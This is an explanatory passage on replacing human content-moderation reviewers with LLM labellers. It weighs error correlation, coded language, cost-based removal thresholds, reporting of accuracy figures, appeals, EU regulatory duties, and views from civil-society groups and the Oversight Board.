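An LLM that makes the same mistakes as a human reviewer can still make the labels worse if it replaces all the reviewers, because it can spread a mistake that only some of them make. Suppose a third of reviewers misread a rule about satire and the model learns their reading. The misreading would then affect all satirical posts instead of a third of them. Mistakes that every reviewer makes don't have this problem, since replacing the reviewers with the model leaves those errors unchanged.

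Several of Meta's early results also reflect how much content was examined, not just how well it was judged. Its AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Reviewers can judge only the items that reach them, while an LLM can examine far more. The results are good evidence that adding an LLM finds more violations, but weaker evidence that it would decide a reviewer's own cases better than the reviewer does.

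Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and has told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Muse Spark needs a separate comparison with human reviewers, even if the policy and the prompt stay the same.

### Whether the test resembles the work

People who break the rules try to avoid looking like earlier violators. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, captioned "- 6 million" followed by a juice-box emoji. The emoji is there because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A labeller could do very well on a golden set of explicit slurs and still fail to understand a caption like this one.

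The news also changes what people post. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes this rise of about a third to real-world events. A golden set collected in autumn 2025 would contain nothing from those events.

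But human reviewers face the same new material, and they may be slower to adapt. A policy team can add a paragraph about juice boxes to a prompt in an afternoon, while briefing thousands of contractors takes much longer. Meta says its new systems adapt quickly to slang and coded language and work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. If a platform has no reviewers for a language, the alternative to an LLM may be no check at all, so even a mediocre labeller could be an improvement.

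That is a strong reply, but an LLM can cover a language and still misclassify cases in it. A platform can use a recent random gold sample from each widely used language to find the kinds of case the LLM classifies reliably. It can then let the LLM decide those and keep sending the rest to people.

### What each kind of mistake costs

Two labellers that make the same number of mistakes can do very different amounts of harm. On Pinterest's golden set for adult content, GPT-5 with the balanced prompt found 13.5 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer, but wrongly marked 16.5 points more of the harmless items. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and π the prevalence. Replacing the reviewer reduces the total cost of mistakes only if

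0.135 × π × M > 0.165 × (1 − π) × F.

About 58% of that golden set were violations, so the LLM is the better choice there if a miss is at least 0.9 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% of items were violations, a miss would have to be at least 121 times as bad. The second figure is probably too high for real traffic, which has fewer edge cases, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on prevalence.

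The same two costs give a rule for acting on a single label. Let q be the probability that the item is a true case. Acting is a mistake only if the item is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − q)F. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the item is a true case, so its expected cost is qM. Acting is therefore cheaper when (1 − q)F < qM, which rearranges to

q > F / (F + M).

On the invented platform, a page that the labeller marks has a 31% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that leaving up a dangerous page or removing a harmless one does $50 of harm on average, and that an expert can check a page immediately for $5 and is always right.

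The first choice is between sending the page to an expert and leaving it up. If the page is harmless, checking it wastes $5, so the cost of a false alarm, F, is $5. If it is dangerous, skipping the check saves $5 but allows $50 of harm, so the cost of a miss, M, is $45. The threshold is therefore 5/50, or 10%, and the page should go to an expert.

When the choice is between removing the page automatically and having an expert check it, the costs are reversed. If the page is harmless, automatic removal does $50 of harm that a $5 check would have prevented, so F is $45. If it is dangerous, automatic removal saves the $5 check, so M is $5. The threshold is now 45/50, or 90%, and 31% is far below it. For all 288,000 marked pages, leaving them up would cost $4.5 million, removing them all $9.9 million, and having experts check them $1.44 million.

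The calculation changes if experts are slow. Suppose a check takes two days, during which leaving a dangerous page up does $20 of harm and hiding a harmless one does $2. Hiding the page until an expert sees it is then justified if the probability that it is dangerous is above 2/22, or about 9%. A platform can reasonably hide a page on evidence that would not justify deleting it, provided someone checks it afterwards.

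People will dispute the dollar figures, and for most real harms no accepted figures exist. The rule is still useful because managers can say whether they agree with the trade-off their threshold implies. A platform that removes pages at 31%, for example, is implicitly treating a miss as more than twice as bad as a wrongful removal, even when no expert is available.

### Averages and individual decisions

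The value of q has to fit the individual item. The 31% is an average over all marked pages, and some will be much more clearly dangerous than others. If experts check a random sample of the pages with the labeller's highest confidence scores and find that at least 90% of every distinguishable kind are dangerous, the platform can justify removing such pages automatically.

An average can also pass a threshold when some of the decisions in it fall well short. Meta reports that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of the items the company acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. The figures cover decisions by all its systems and reviewers, not just LLMs. An average of 91% just passes the invented platform's threshold for removal,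 but four-fifths of the actions could be 98% correct and the rest only 63% correct.

An error rate can also look far lower when its denominator is larger. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That figure and a 9% error rate could describe the same system, since the first is a share of everything people post and the second is a share of the posts Meta acts on. If the invented platform removed every marked page, 69% of its removals would be wrong, but it could truthfully say that it had wrongly removed only 2% of its pages.

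### Finding and reversing mistakes

Software can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. A bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025, though the company does not say that an LLM was involved. But a single fault is often easier to undo than the scattered mistakes of tired reviewers. If the platform has stored which model and prompt it used for each decision, it can rerun the corrected system on every affected item.

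Platforms also rely on users to report wrongful removals. In 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation*, the artist Tiana Oreglia says Pinterest has repeatedly removed anatomy references she keeps there, particularly pictures of women, even fully clothed ones. The flagged items included a painting of two clothed women embracing and a stock photo, flagged for self-harm, of a man holding a gun on a telephone. Oreglia usually wins her appeals, but they take time, and she could lose her account after too many removals. Pinterest replied that it uses both AI and human review, and that a person looks at each appeal and restores content removed by mistake.

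These complaints don't show how accurate Pinterest's labeller is. They come from people who believe the company wronged them, and nobody knows how many correct removals there were for each wrong one. Users also can't tell whether an LLM, an older classifier or a person made a given decision. 404 Media notes that removing pictures of women is common on social media and began before generative AI.

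The complaints are better evidence of the harm a mistake does and of what an appeal fails to fix. One illustrator, who advertises their work as entirely hand-drawn, found that Pinterest had tagged it "AI modified". Each appeal succeeded within a day or two, but Pinterest then tagged the next drawings. This had happened three times. The reviewer had corrected individual labels but not whatever was producing them.

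A good appeals process makes automatic removal easier to justify, though perhaps by less than one might expect. If appeals halved the average harm of a wrongful removal on the invented platform, from $50 to $25, the threshold for removing a page without a check would fall from 90% to 80%. Appeals help even less with misses. A parent who has followed the advice about aspirin can report the page, but the child's illness may be irreversible.

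### Four uses of the same label

Because the threshold depends on what happens next, a label can be good enough for one purpose and not for another.

When silver labels are used only to measure how common violations are, no single label leads to any action, so no threshold applies to individual items, and gold labels can correct the overall bias. Meta said in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violations. Human measurements can also shift. The measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram had just risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

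Using similar LLMs to enforce a policy and to measure the result can make enforcement look more effective than it is. Meta credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. The drop may well be real, but if the measuring model missed the same kinds of violations as the enforcing model, it would overlook those left on the platform, and measured prevalence would fall more than actual prevalence. Human labels on part of the sample would reveal this.

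When silver labels are used to train a student classifier, a wrong label affects users only through the classifier's output. The threshold therefore applies to that output and depends on how the platform uses it.

*Queueing for review.* On the invented platform, an LLM can send a page to review if there is at least a 10% chance that the page is dangerous, because an expert makes the decision. An LLM can also take items out of the queue. WYSU (2025), a US public radio station, reported that Meta was using LLMs to screen out posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules, so that reviewers could spend their time on likelier violations.

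Taking a page out of the queue is a decision to leave it up. Across the invented platform, a page the labeller leaves unmarked has only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so skipping expert review is easy to justify. In a queue of user reports where 60% of pages were dangerous, a page the same labeller left unmarked would have a 13% chance of being dangerous. That is above the threshold, so experts should still review the unmarked pages in that queue.

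*Deciding about a person or their content.* On the invented platform, automatic removal requires at least a 90% chance that the label is correct, and harsher penalties require more. If wrongly closing an account did $500 of harm and a check still cost $5, the threshold would be 99%. Meta's decision to keep people in charge of police reports and appeals against disabled accounts fits this reasoning, because a false alarm in either case can do someone lasting damage.

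### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, allows platforms to moderate automatically, but Article 15 requires them to report on it at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, the largest platforms must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Most small companies are exempt.

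The Act does not specify which error rate a platform should report. A company could report the share of automated removals that it later reversed, which would give some information about false alarms among people who appealed but none about missed violations. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate, measured on a random gold sample in each language, would be much more informative.

Users also have rights over individual decisions. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts someone's content must explain why and say whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain, and the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". An LLM may therefore make the original decision and help with the complaint, but it can't settle the complaint alone. The crowd workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions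 accepted most of them, so staff who see the LLM's verdict first may add little independent judgement, which would weaken this protection.

The EU's AI Act regulates data quality only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Providers must also manage how they label the data and examine it for bias. The high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits. It doesn't include ordinary moderation of posts and adverts, so Article 10 would cover a silver dataset for a classifier that ranks CVs but not one for a spam classifier.

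Article 10 doesn't forbid silver labels, and human labels contain errors too. But a provider that had never compared its silver labels with gold ones would struggle to show that they were as free of errors as possible, or that the errors didn't fall mainly on one group of applicants. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above, so providers should check which date is in force.

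### What outside groups ask for

Few of the groups that comment on moderation now expect platforms to go back to human review alone. In 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called for automated moderation to be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. EFF's York and McSherry (2026) recall that position in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, but their title accepts that automated moderation will not be temporary.

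In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) describes human moderators as vital for understanding context, but says their work is expensive, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. It finds automated moderation lacking in transparency and fairness. When ECNL published the research, it wrote that its main complaint about LLMs is that platforms have adopted them without any known systematic assessment of the effect on human rights.

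The harm from a missed violation also varies by place. In *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, the Association for Progressive Communications objects to Meta's decision in May 2026 to cut 8,000 jobs, including some in the teams that deal with abuse. The association argues that people in the Global South will suffer most, because earlier moderation failures there allowed online abuse to turn into persecution offline. If that is right, a single global threshold is a mistake. A post that can wait in the queue in one country may need hiding immediately in another, even if the LLM gives both the same probability.

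The Oversight Board was more welcoming. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that Meta's plan could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material. But they warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm and coded language and might not keep up with a sudden crisis. They asked for independent oversight and regular audits of actual performance, and urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, including results from deliberate attempts to make the models fail.

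The Oversight Board opened a public consultation on 1 October 2026, described in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The consultation asks how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models. The Board will use the answers to write guidance for the whole industry. It will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's LLM system, which could let it examine evidence that outsiders can't see. Outsiders will be able to check its conclusions only if Meta agrees to publish separate false-positive and miss rates for each policy and language.
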